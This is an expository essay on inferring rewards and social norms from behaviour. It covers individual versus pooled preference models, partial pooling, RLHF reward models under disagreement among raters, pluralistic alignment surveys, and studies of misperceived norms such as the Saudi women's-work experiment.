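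The researchers used the estimates to predict how the same students would behave in new games. This is a harder test than the one in the Swiss train study, which scored its types on the same answers used to fit them. In the trust games, a partner could either choose 600 points for each player or trust the student. A trusted student could keep 1,200 points and leave the partner nothing, or give the partner 900 at a personal cost that ranged from 0 to 900 points. In the other games, students could pay to reward or punish a partner for an earlier choice.

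| Basis for the prediction | Variation explained, trust games | Variation explained, reward and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and background only | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Plus the student's type | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| Plus the student's own estimates | 34.3% | 25.1% |
| Plus both | 37.4% | 30.2% |

A student's type predicted behavior as well as a separate estimate for that student, even though the three types describe everyone's preferences with 12 numbers and the individual estimates use 640. The individual estimates contain some real information that the types miss, since using both predicts best, but it adds only about three percentage points. The rest of the detail seems to be mostly noise, even with 117 choices per student.

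Bruhin and colleagues did not test a one-person model on the new games, so the table cannot show whether types predict behaviour there better than an average does. Some of the 34.9 per cent must come from the price, because most people return trust more readily when it costs them little, and a one-person model would predict that too. The only direct comparison uses the students' original choices, to which the one-person model gives a typical probability of 75 per cent and the three-type model 80 per cent. These figures are calculated from the published likelihoods for the first session.

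Some predictions based on the types were also clearly wrong. The model predicted that students who were averse to being behind would never return trust, but they did so about as often as the moderately altruistic ones. It also predicted that neither altruistic type would ever punish partners who chose an unfair split over an equal one, but both did. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that people respond more strongly when a kind or hostile act is obvious, and their model does not measure how obvious an act is.

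The same types may not appear in other populations either. Bruhin and colleagues point to a study of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, in which about two-thirds disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind. There was no separate type of this kind among the Zurich students.

### Matching what others give

People's generosity can also depend on what others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured this in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* with 44 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

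Each student filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen member's table determined their actual contribution, so anyone who filled it in carelessly risked losing money.

The average of the 44 tables rises steadily, which suggests that people give more when others do, but somewhat less than the others give. Half of the students followed a rising pattern, though only four matched the others' contributions exactly. Thirteen students, about 30 per cent, wrote zero in every row. Another six raised their contributions until the others gave about half of their tokens, then lowered them. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. The average therefore overstates what the free riders give and, because they pull it down, generally understates what the cooperating students give.

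An average rule like this can mislead when people interact repeatedly. Suppose half of a population gives 10 tokens in the first round and then matches what the others in their group gave on average in the previous round, while the other half never gives anything. On average, these people give half of what others give, although nobody follows that rule. In random groups of four, the average contribution falls from 5 tokens in the first round to 0.9 in the sixth. Four agents that start at 5 tokens and follow the average rule would each be giving 0.16 by then. Most of the difference comes from the one group in sixteen that contains only matchers, who keep giving 10 tokens each throughout the game.

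The tables contain information that ordinary demonstrations would miss. If the other three members give nothing, a perfect matcher and a free rider both give nothing, so an observer can't tell them apart from a recording of that round. The observer would have to see both people in a more generous group.

### Ten onions a player

The best argument for averaging is still the shortage of data about each person. In Zurich, 117 choices per student were barely enough for individual estimates. The cooking game produced about ten traces per player, far too few to fit each player a separate reward network with about 4,000 adjustable weights.

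A more modest approach would keep the pooled reward for moving and cooking, and estimate only each player's tendency to share. Even this estimate is uncertain with ten onions. Partial pooling helps by combining each player's own record with the group's.

Suppose a player shares 4 of 10 onions, or 40 per cent. Across all players in the cooking game, 16 per cent of the traces ended at the bridge. The designer can treat this group rate as if it were ten further observations of the same player, of which 1.6 were shared:

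(4 + 1.6) / (10 + 10) = 0.28

The estimate is 28 per cent, halfway between the player's own rate and the group's, because each is weighted as ten observations. With more data on the player, the estimate moves closer to the player's own rate.

| Player's record | Player's own rate | Estimate with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 12% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 8% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 28% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 38% |

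Partial pooling also keeps the estimated reward finite when someone always makes the same choice. For a player who shared 0 of 10 onions, the estimated sharing rate of 8 per cent corresponds to an r of −2.4.

The number ten was an assumption. The right number depends on how much players really differ:

worth of the group rate = p(1 − p) / v − 1

where p is the group rate and v is the variance of the players' true rates. At a group rate of 16 per cent, ten observations is right if players' true rates typically differ from the group's by 11 percentage points. The group average and a player's own ten onions are then equally good guides, each typically wrong by 11 points, and the combination is wrong by about 8. If players differ by less than that, a designer who has to choose would do better to use the group average than the player's own record.

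If people differ by 25 points, the group rate counts as only about one observation, and the estimate rises to 38 per cent. In the two-type office, where people differ enormously, it counts as half an observation. With that weight, a newcomer who shares lunch on the first day has a 73 per cent chance of sharing on the second, which matches the exact calculation.

The designer also has to decide which group to borrow from. Suppose Latino players shared 20 per cent of their onions and White players 13 per cent (these rates are invented). A Latino and a White player who each shared 4 of 10 onions would get estimates of 30 and 26.5 per cent. The gap falls below one percentage point after 100 onions, but an AI system that meets people only briefly would treat them differently because of their ethnic label. Borrowing from all players together avoids this, but loses some accuracy if the groups do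 differ.

Pulling everyone's estimate towards one average works badly when the group consists of distinct types. If most players never share, an estimate of 8 per cent is too high for nearly everyone with a record of 0 out of 10. A mixture model handles this better because it uses data from similar people to estimate each person. In the Zurich predictions by type, for example, each student's prediction used the choices of everyone in the same type.

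### Caring about a partner or liking the task

Even unlimited data about one person may not reveal how altruistic that person is. In Zurich, the researchers knew what every option was worth in francs, both to the student and to the partner. In a kitchen, an observer has to infer what each cook wants as well as how much each cares about the other. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, the study by Villin and Dimitrakakis, works out when this is possible. In a group of n agents, its formula for agent i's total reward becomes

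R_i = r_i + λ_i / (n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' own rewards)

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, and λ_i is now the weight it puts on the others' average.

Suppose passing an onion changes a chef's own reward by a and her partner's by b, so that her total reward for passing is a + λb. She passes 62 per cent of the time to a partner for whom b is 2, which in the noisy-choice model means a + 2λ = 0.5. She may enjoy passing onions and not care about her partner (a = 0.5, λ = 0), or she may dislike the effort but care about her partner a good deal (a = −0.5, λ = 0.5). Observing more shifts with the same partner would make the 62 per cent estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

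Now she works with somebody who benefits half as much, so b is 1. If she passes half the time, then a + λ = 0, and the only solution to both equations is a = −0.5 and λ = 0.5. If she still passes 62 per cent of the time, she likes passing onions regardless of how much her partner benefits. We couldn't separate a from λ if the second partner benefited exactly as much as the first.

In this example, the observer already knows what each partner gains. In the general problem, the observer has to infer that too, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose a chef gets one extra point for putting an onion on the bridge and loses one point for every step it lies there. If her partner always takes the onion after one step, the bonus and the penalty cancel, and she behaves as she would without them. An observer therefore can't rule out this reward, even if they know her λ. With a partner who leaves the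 onion there for five steps, she would lose four points per gift, so she would pass fewer onions. The observer can therefore find out whether she has this reward by watching her with the slower partner.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees each agent in two sufficiently different groups can recover every agent's λ exactly, as well as the agents' own rewards. A population with one more agent than a group can hold may be enough, and in the best case three groups are sufficient. The theorem assumes that the observer has seen enough behaviour to know each agent's choice probabilities exactly, along with how consistently the agents choose.

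### Three chefs in three pairs

In the kitchen test, the first of the three simulated chefs earned a point for delivering soup, the third for cooking it, and the second for both. Their λ values lay between −0.25 and 0. The learning program received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among all three pairs. The researchers then built an AI partner from the learned rewards, varied its λ from hostile to generous, and measured how well a chef did alongside it.

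| Method | Error in λ | Error in own rewards | Error in the AI's behaviour | Error in the partner's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| One pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Rival IRL method, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying the chefs | | | 0.188 | 0.548 |

In the first two columns, random guessing would produce an error of 1. The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same method and the same amount of data. Seeing the chefs with different partners reduced the error in their own rewards by a factor of 14 and the error in the partner's results by a factor of 13.

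When the researchers made the rival method's AI more altruistic by raising its λ, the chef beside it did no better and sometimes did worse, because the AI was acting on a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted.

The errors in λ may be larger than they look, because they depend on how random guessing is defined. If it means guessing anywhere in the program's allowed range of −5 to 5, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, which is as wide as the chefs' whole range of altruism. The low errors in the partner's results are therefore better evidence that the method worked.

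The model gives each agent a single λ that stays the same whoever it works with, which is a particular problem with people. In Zurich, the average λ was 0.35 when students were ahead and 0.09 when they were behind, and it rose after a kind act. Suppose the chef in the earlier example passes fewer onions to her second partner because that partner is already winning. The two equations would still have a solution, but it would be wrong, because they hold λ fixed and so explain the whole change by how much the partner benefits. The model also assumes that everyone already knows what the others want, which is plausible for colleagues but less so for strangers who meet for one minute in a video game.

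### A shared goal and a personal part

Another way to use everyone's data while keeping individuals distinct is to assume that they share a goal. Chen and colleagues wrote this in 2020 as

reward of strategy i = task reward + α_i × strategy reward i

Their program learns one neural network for the shared task and one for each strategy. It also penalizes the distance between each combined reward and the task reward, so that whatever the demonstrators have in common ends up in the task network. They tested it on two simulated control problems and a robot that plays table tennis, and report that the recovered task reward correlated highly with the true one.

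Treating soup-making as the shared task and generosity as the personal part of the cooking game fits Chen and colleagues' method poorly. They assume that every demonstrator is close to optimal at the task and differs only in style, but a player who gives away 4 onions in 10 makes noticeably less soup.

The form of the penalty also affects which value counts as common to the group. Suppose sharing is worth 0, 0.1 and 0.8 to three players. If their own rewards are held fixed and weighted equally, the paper's penalty on absolute distance makes the common value 0.1, the median. A penalty on squared distance would make it 0.3, the mean. Nothing in the players' behaviour favours either value.

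### Careless or ungenerous

A low sharing rate can reflect carelessness or confusion as well as a lack of concern, as the cooking game's measure of onions per soup showed. Beliaev and Pedarsani try to separate the two by estimating a β for each person. Their program updates the common reward in proportion to

sum over people of β_i × (person i's average feature counts − counts the model expects from person i)

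If their mismatches are equal, a demonstrator with a β of 3 moves the common reward three times as much as one with a β of 1. This weighting makes sense if everyone is trying to do the same job and some are clumsy, but if people want different things, it gives the most influence to those who act most predictably, whether or not they are generous.

The separation is incomplete, because each person's behaviour still depends only on the product of β and reward, as their own derivation confirms.

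Villin and Dimitrakakis's newer method relaxes the assumption that people follow the noisy-choice model exactly. It first estimates how each agent probably behaves, then rates a possible reward as more plausible the smaller the gap between that behaviour and a good noisy response to the other agents. On random games with three players, its error in λ was 0.024, compared with 0.040 for a version that assumed exact noisy choice. But the simulated agents did follow the noisy-choice model, so this doesn't show that the method works for people who make systematic mistakes. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measures of the gap capture human irrationality.

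The Zurich experiment handled consistency more simply, by varying the price. Suppose someone gives 62 per cent of the time when giving one franc costs 0.25. Their λ might be 0.5, with rather inconsistent choices (β = 2), or 0.275, with very consistent ones (β = 20). At a price of 0.5, the first person would still give half the time and the second about 1 per cent of the time. The price at which someone switches from giving to keeping shows their λ, and how abruptly they switch shows their β.

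Researchers could do the same with onions in the six new kitchens, which Oliveira and colleagues used only for the agents. If each person played in all six, a player who cares somewhat about the other chef should share when the bridge is close and stop when it is far. A player who never worked out what the exclamation mark meant would probably share very little in any kitchen.

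## Language models: pooled ratings and the opinions of groups

Chatbot developers also learn reward functions from people's choices, but they usually know much less about each person than the Zurich researchers did. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the example of LM Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. One of its data sets holds 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user on average.

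In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers pool all the raters' choices and use the noisy-choice model for two options to fit one reward function, called a reward model. They then train the language model to give answers that get a high reward, without letting it drift too far from its original behaviour. Raters only have to judge behaviour, whereas a cook or a driver has to produce the behaviour that the reward is learned from. Developers therefore don't have to compute what behaviour a guessed reward would produce, as they do in maximum-entropy IRL. The result is still a single pooled reward, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person it describes a "mythical user".

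### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit of benefit and 40 per cent prefer answer B by 10. B's mean benefit is 3.4 units higher than A's, because 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. But if all raters always pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher pooled reward.

If raters follow the noisy-choice model instead, the pooled reward in this example favours B, as the mean does. A rater who prefers A by 1 unit picks it only 73 per cent of the time, while one who prefers B by 10 picks B almost every time. A therefore wins 0.6 × 0.73, or 44 per cent, of comparisons. The strong minority gains some influence because the mild majority chooses less consistently.

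That influence is limited, because once more than 68 per cent of raters prefer A by 1 unit, A wins most comparisons however strongly the others prefer B. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses an example with a 70 per cent majority. If the other 30 per cent prefer B by 10 units, A wins 51.2 per cent of the comparisons. The pooled reward then favours A by 0.05, although the mean benefit favours B by 2.3.

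Aouad and colleagues also show that raters with firmer preferences can lose influence. When the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the pooled reward points in the direction of a weighted mean of the raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater picks one answer over the other. The same quantity measured how strongly the office colleagues responded to a change. On a single pair, it is 0.25 for an undecided rater and about 0.01 for one who picks the same answer 99 per cent of the time.

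Mean benefit is also an imperfect measure. A rater who prefers B by 10 units would pick A about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one who prefers B by 20 units about once in 485 million. No realistic number of choices could distinguish these two raters, yet the mean in the 70/30 example falls from −2.3 to −5.3 if the minority prefers B by 20 units instead of 10.

### Ranking by Borda count

With more than two answers, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the pooled reward ranks them by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

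Borda count of an answer = average probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer

The proof assumes that raters see every pair equally often. In a hypothetical example, a company asks students to rate a chatbot that helps with college admissions. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money.

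Ranking by Borda count can also favour an answer that few people love. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally common types of reader who rate summaries. The first three columns show how much each type benefits, and the last column follows from the noisy-choice model.

| Summary | Prefers long | Prefers short | Slightly prefers medium | Mean benefit | Borda count |
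|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest mean benefit but narrowly wins on Borda count.

The result also depends on which answers the developers choose to compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the raters value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest mean benefit, 5. It also has the highest Borda count if the third answer makes up 2 per cent of the alternatives shown to raters, but the first answer overtakes it at 4 per cent. More data would not fix this, because the Borda count itself has changed.

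To see how common such reversals might be, the researchers inferred rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Choosing different comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These figures depend on the inferred rewards, because the survey participants never compared the options in pairs.

Developers can check for some kinds of disagreement without knowing who the raters are. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, a 2026 paper, proves that a single reward fits pooled choices exactly only if the odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1. Suppose half of the raters are indifferent, while the other half prefer A to B by 2 units and B to C by 2 units. A then beats B, and B beats C, 69 per cent of the time. A single reward would require A to beat C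 83 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 74 per cent. Raters who disagree can still pass the check, as the three types of summary reader do exactly.

### Recovering the mean from anonymous choices

In the 70/30 example, A wins 51.2 per cent of the comparisons. It would win just as often if every rater preferred A by 0.05 units. B has the higher mean benefit in the first case and A in the second, so nobody can tell from one choice per rater which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by mean benefit from such data. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of noisy choice, and showed that standard estimation methods also can't recover how much raters differ.

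Gölz and colleagues calculated how much benefit this could lose. With benefits between 0 and 1 and a β of 5, every method that uses one comparison per person will, for some population, achieve at most about 39 per cent of the best possible mean benefit. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least twice as bad as this limit. A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit by searching for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. These are worst cases, so they do not show how much benefit a typical chatbot loses.

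Recovering the mean requires either an extra assumption or extra data. Aouad and colleagues assume that differences between people are symmetric, so that for every rater who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the answer with the higher mean benefit, and their method learns a reward that agrees with as many majority choices as possible. In tests on simulated raters modelled on real people, without imposing symmetry, the method disagreed with the population's true mean preferences 8 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for standard RLHF. The method recovers which answer is better but not by how much, and it would get the lopsided 70/30 example wrong.

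In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the time each rater takes to choose. They assume a person accumulates noisy evidence for the two answers until it reaches a threshold, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. In the 70/30 example, the minority would take about a fifth as long as the majority. They weight each choice according to its response time, and the weighted average approaches the true mean even if every rater is anonymous and chooses only once.

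The method depends on everyone having the same threshold. If some raters are hastier, it could count their haste as strong feeling. Reading time needs a separate correction, which matters more for long chatbot answers than for the choices between sooner and later rewards that Echenique and colleagues used as their real-world test. Standard data sets for training language models don't record response times, though the researchers say that adding them would take little effort.

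Aiyer and Shao instead ask the same person to compare the same two answers several times. The obvious estimate of how much someone prefers A is the logarithm of A's wins divided by B's wins, but this is infinite for someone who always picks A, as it was for the colleague who shared ten times out of ten. One of their methods replaces it with

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L)

where W and L are the numbers of times the person picks A and B, and the second bracket is zero if L is zero. (This version sets β to 1.) Someone who picks A three times out of four gets an estimate of 0.83, and someone who picks it all four times gets 2.08. The average error of this estimate shrinks exponentially as the number of repeats grows. To detect a difference in mean benefit half as large, each person therefore needs only a fixed number of extra comparisons. A simpler method that cuts off extreme estimates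 needs about four times as many.

The proof treats repeated choices as independent. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a mild preference look strong.

Shirali and colleagues found another way to use extra data, by having one rater of each type judge the same pair. With two types whose rewards for A over B are r₁ and r₂, the odds that both pick A rather than both pick B are

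exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) = exp(r₁ + r₂)

The cases where the types agree can therefore be used to infer the sum of their rewards, which is twice the mean. In a test with three simulated types and the language model Llama-3-8B, the method raised the reward model's agreement with the true mean from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. It discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, no method that trains the language model directly on such choices can use those pairs and still guarantee the right answer.

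### What the remedies give up

Some methods do not reduce each answer to a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, train a model to predict a distribution of scores, which is wide when people are likely to disagree. In 2023 they trained reward models on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of the jailbreaks. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of the predicted distribution, the better of their two versions preferred the harmful answer for 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent.

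The disagreement in that test came from two sets of instructions, so the test is weak evidence about disagreement between groups of people. A distribution of scores also doesn't show who would give the low ones. Ranking responses by the low end could still favor one that leaves out the Pell Grant, because the lowest scores for mentioning it come from high-income students who find it mildly annoying. Anonymous choices also aren't enough to work out how much raters differ, so the width of the distribution depends partly on the shape the designer assumes.

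Another approach infers a profile for each user from their earlier choices and makes the reward depend on it. It can serve people with opposite tastes, but it gives up anonymity and needs several choices per person. With fewer than three votes from each user, most of a profile would have to come from the group, as in partial pooling. Shirali and colleagues suggest learning a reward for each type of user and averaging those rewards. This makes good use of the data if developers can identify the types, but they have to train and store a model for each type.

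Developers can also choose the answer that is best for whichever group benefits least. This protects minorities, but it can sacrifice a large benefit to everyone else for a small gain to one group. It also requires comparing scores between groups, which can't be done from their choices alone. Suppose one group scores answers A and B at 3 and 2, and another scores them at 1 and 2. The lowest score is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the rule selects B. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its choices, but the lowest scores become 3 for A and 2 for B, so the rule now selects A. Shirali and colleagues rule out this way of combining rewards for that reason. A developer could still use it after setting a common zero point, but setting that point is a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from the ratings.

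### Many views within one demographic group

Developers sometimes want a language model to show how opinions divide in a population, instead of learning one reward for it. A simple approach is to tell the model it is a person from a certain country and ask it a survey question. This tends to represent the group as one typical person. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, found that models prompted this way put too much probability on one answer when real opinion was divided. Their main data set covers 2,088 survey questions and 131 countries. In 57 per cent of its country–question pairs, no answer had more than 60 per cent support.

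Their alternative divides each country into demographic groups and gives each group several views:

1. Divide the population by age and gender, adding education, religion or ethnicity if a language model judges them relevant to the question. This gives about 32 groups on average.
2. Have a language model invent a typical person for each group and write one to three different views that such a person might hold.
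3. Have a language model answer the survey question from each point of view, recording the probability of every answer.
4. Average these probabilities within each group, then across groups.

Wu and colleagues compared the predictions with real survey results using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for a perfect match. Across four language models and two sets of questions, the distance was 8.4 to 26.4 per cent smaller than for Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that produces one distribution of answers for each broad community.

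The appendix reports what happened when the researchers removed parts of the method. These are the errors on the main set of questions:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| Several views, no demographic groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| Demographic groups, one view each | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
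| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |

Limiting each group to one view raised the error by 7 to 44 per cent. With three of the four models, the result was worse than Modular Pluralism's, despite the much finer demographic detail. Dropping the groups but keeping several views raised the error less. On a smaller set of health and environment questions, limiting each group to one view raised the error for three models but reduced it by 16 per cent for Mistral-7B.

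These results suggest that variation within groups matters, but Mistral-7B, not people, wrote all the views. The method gives every view in a group equal weight because nobody knows how common each one is. For a non-religious, university-educated Belgian man under 65, the model wrote one view that Germany has too much influence in the European Union, one that it has too little, and one that it has about the right amount. The method counts each view as a third of that group, regardless of how many real Belgians in the group hold it.

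Asking a model for different views could therefore improve the scores just by spreading out the predictions. Two findings are evidence that this is not the whole explanation. When one answer had more than 60 per cent support in the real survey, the method's predictions stayed about as concentrated as other methods' predictions. Wu and colleagues also used individual survey records to check 79 per cent of the demographic groups, and found that asking for several views reduced the error within groups by 30 per cent.

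Other results give less reason to trust the invented views. When a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote them, the views changed substantially. The predictions became slightly worse on the main questions and clearly worse on the health and environment ones. Weighting all groups equally also worked slightly better overall than weighting them by estimated share of the population. The population weights should have worked better if those shares and the predictions for each group were accurate. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for the larger groups, and say the method should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

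### Whose judgements define success

A model can match a country's overall opinions exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent of people choose option A, and in the other, 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts that half of the country chooses A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

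They argue that developers should therefore specify whose judgements define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Dividing people into smaller groups reveals more differences, but each group contains fewer survey respondents, so chance affects the results more. Predicting one user's choices well does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels useful for choosing whose answers to compare, but they warn against assuming that everyone with the same label shares a view.

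Developers also have to decide how the system should handle disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between covering the range of views people hold, answering faithfully from a specified point of view, and matching how common each answer is. A chatbot that describes three positions on car-free streets may cover the debate well without indicating that half the city supports one of them.

A system that must give one answer still needs some way to combine people's preferences. Shirali and colleagues favour the mean reward as the default, but say that policymakers may have reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight. They advise against treating the trained model as a statement of what its users collectively value, even when developers have estimated the mean correctly. They regard it as a tool for making decisions, because it can reproduce patterns in people's choices without reflecting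 their underlying interests or values.

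## When average behaviour is not the group's norm

A pooled reward can misdescribe a group because the members differ or because there is too little data. But even if everyone in the group had the same reward, the noisy-choice model were exactly right, and the demonstrations were unlimited, the fitted reward might still not be the group's norm. A norm depends on what people believe about one another, and recordings of behaviour don't contain those beliefs.

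### What makes a rule a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives four conditions for a social norm to exist in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Enough people in the group must have:

- awareness of the rule, and of the kind of situation it applies to
- empirical expectations, meaning that they expect enough others to follow it
- normative expectations, meaning that they think enough others expect them to follow it
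- a conditional preference, meaning that they prefer to follow the rule if those expectations hold, but not necessarily otherwise

The conditional preference separates a norm from a shared habit. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Following a social norm also tends to require some sacrifice, so someone who stops expecting others to cooperate will usually stop cooperating.

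To see why this matters for a learned reward, take two offices in which everyone shares a spare sandwich 75 per cent of the time. The pooled reward is r = 1.1 in both. In the easy-going office, people simply like sharing that much. In the dutiful office, they would rather keep the sandwich but respond to what they think their colleagues expect:

r = −1 + 3 × (fraction of colleagues they think expect them to share)

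Everyone in the dutiful office believes that fraction is 70 per cent, which gives r = 1.1. Then a staff survey shows that the true figure is 20 per cent. Sharing falls to 40 per cent in the dutiful office but stays at 75 per cent in the easy-going office. Nobody could have used earlier recordings to tell the offices apart, however many there were, because nobody's beliefs changed during them.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini draws a related distinction between descriptive norms, which concern what people do, and injunctive norms, which concern what they approve of. IRL fits its reward to what people do. As the Hot or Cool Institute points out, people respond to what they think others do and expect, and they may be wrong. So a researcher has to measure what people approve of separately from what they think others approve of.

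### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured both in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives took a job. They invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to sessions in Riyadh, each with about 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew half of the others in his session. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

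The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and asked what had happened since.

| | Men not shown the figure | Men shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
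| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of support among neighbours | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant, although the follow-up results are self-reported and cover only 76 per cent of the husbands.

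The men could have been exaggerating their support to please the researchers, so Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this with a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. Of those asked directly, 82 per cent supported women working outside the home. Other participants reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid their answer to any one of them. The researchers compared responses to lists with and without the statement about women and estimated support at 80 per cent.

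According to the men in the follow-up survey, 61 per cent of their wives had been working at the time of the experiment, but only 8 per cent had been working outside the home. An IRL program that learned only from this behaviour would infer that the families are happy for wives to do paid work but strongly averse to their doing it outside the home. A designer who presented that aversion as one of the men's values would attribute to them a view that most of them reject.

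The fitted reward would also mispredict how men behave after seeing the figure. Among men who did not see it, 23.5 per cent signed up for the job service, which corresponds to an r of −1.18 for the service over the gift card. Seeing the figure changed neither option, so a reward that depends only on the options predicts the same rate for men who saw it. In fact, 32.0 per cent of them signed up, which corresponds to an r of −0.75. Part of the men's apparent dislike of the job service came from a mistaken belief about their neighbours.

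Recording each man's guess would have helped. Among the men who did not see the figure, 31 per cent of those who had guessed too high signed up, compared with 21 per cent of the rest. A program that used the guess as a feature could have predicted a sign-up rate of around 31 per cent once everyone knew that support was high. The actual rate was 32 per cent, but the close match is partly luck. The prediction rests on only 55 men, and men who think well of their neighbours' views may differ from the others in other ways.

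Misjudging their neighbours explained only part of the men's behaviour. Two-thirds of the men who saw the true figure still took the gift card. A man can believe that women should be allowed to work outside the home and not want his own wife to do it, and she may not want to either. Bursztyn and colleagues call the situation "pluralistic ignorance", in which most people hold an opinion but think most others hold the opposite one. Their data fit that description loosely, because the average man in the hotel guessed that a majority agreed with him. Perhaps the disapproval of a large minority was enough to put men off.

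A second experiment gave the information to women. About 300 women had shown interest in making survey calls from home, and a survey company offered them a choice between that job and a version in shopping malls that paid 20 per cent more. Of those who received no information, 18 per cent chose the mall job. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who first learned that 82 per cent of young married men support women working outside the home. Of the women given this information, 26 per cent turned up for the mall job, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

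Later researchers asked male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh the same two questions about women's work. According to *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, they largely confirmed that people underestimate support, but found markedly different patterns when they asked about the effects on the family. The misperception therefore may not extend to every question about working women.

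By Bicchieri's definition, there could have been a norm against wives working outside the home, if enough men thought others expected them to keep their wives at home and did so for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that some norms persist even though they are widely unpopular. If there was such a norm, the pooled reward would favour the behaviour it required, but would misrepresent what most of the men privately thought and fail to show how quickly the behaviour could change.

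### Rules that people endorse but don't follow

The opposite mismatch occurs among the Mukogodo Maasai of Kenya. They say that they prefer sons, but their caregivers treat daughters better, as the anthropologist Lee Cronk documented over many years. In *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, Cronk (2007) explains that Maasai in general prefer sons, so saying they do too supports the Mukogodo's claim to be genuine Maasai, which some of their neighbours dispute. He attributes the better treatment of daughters to the Mukogodo's poverty. A man in this society needs wealth to marry, so a daughter is more likely than a son to give her parents grandchildren.

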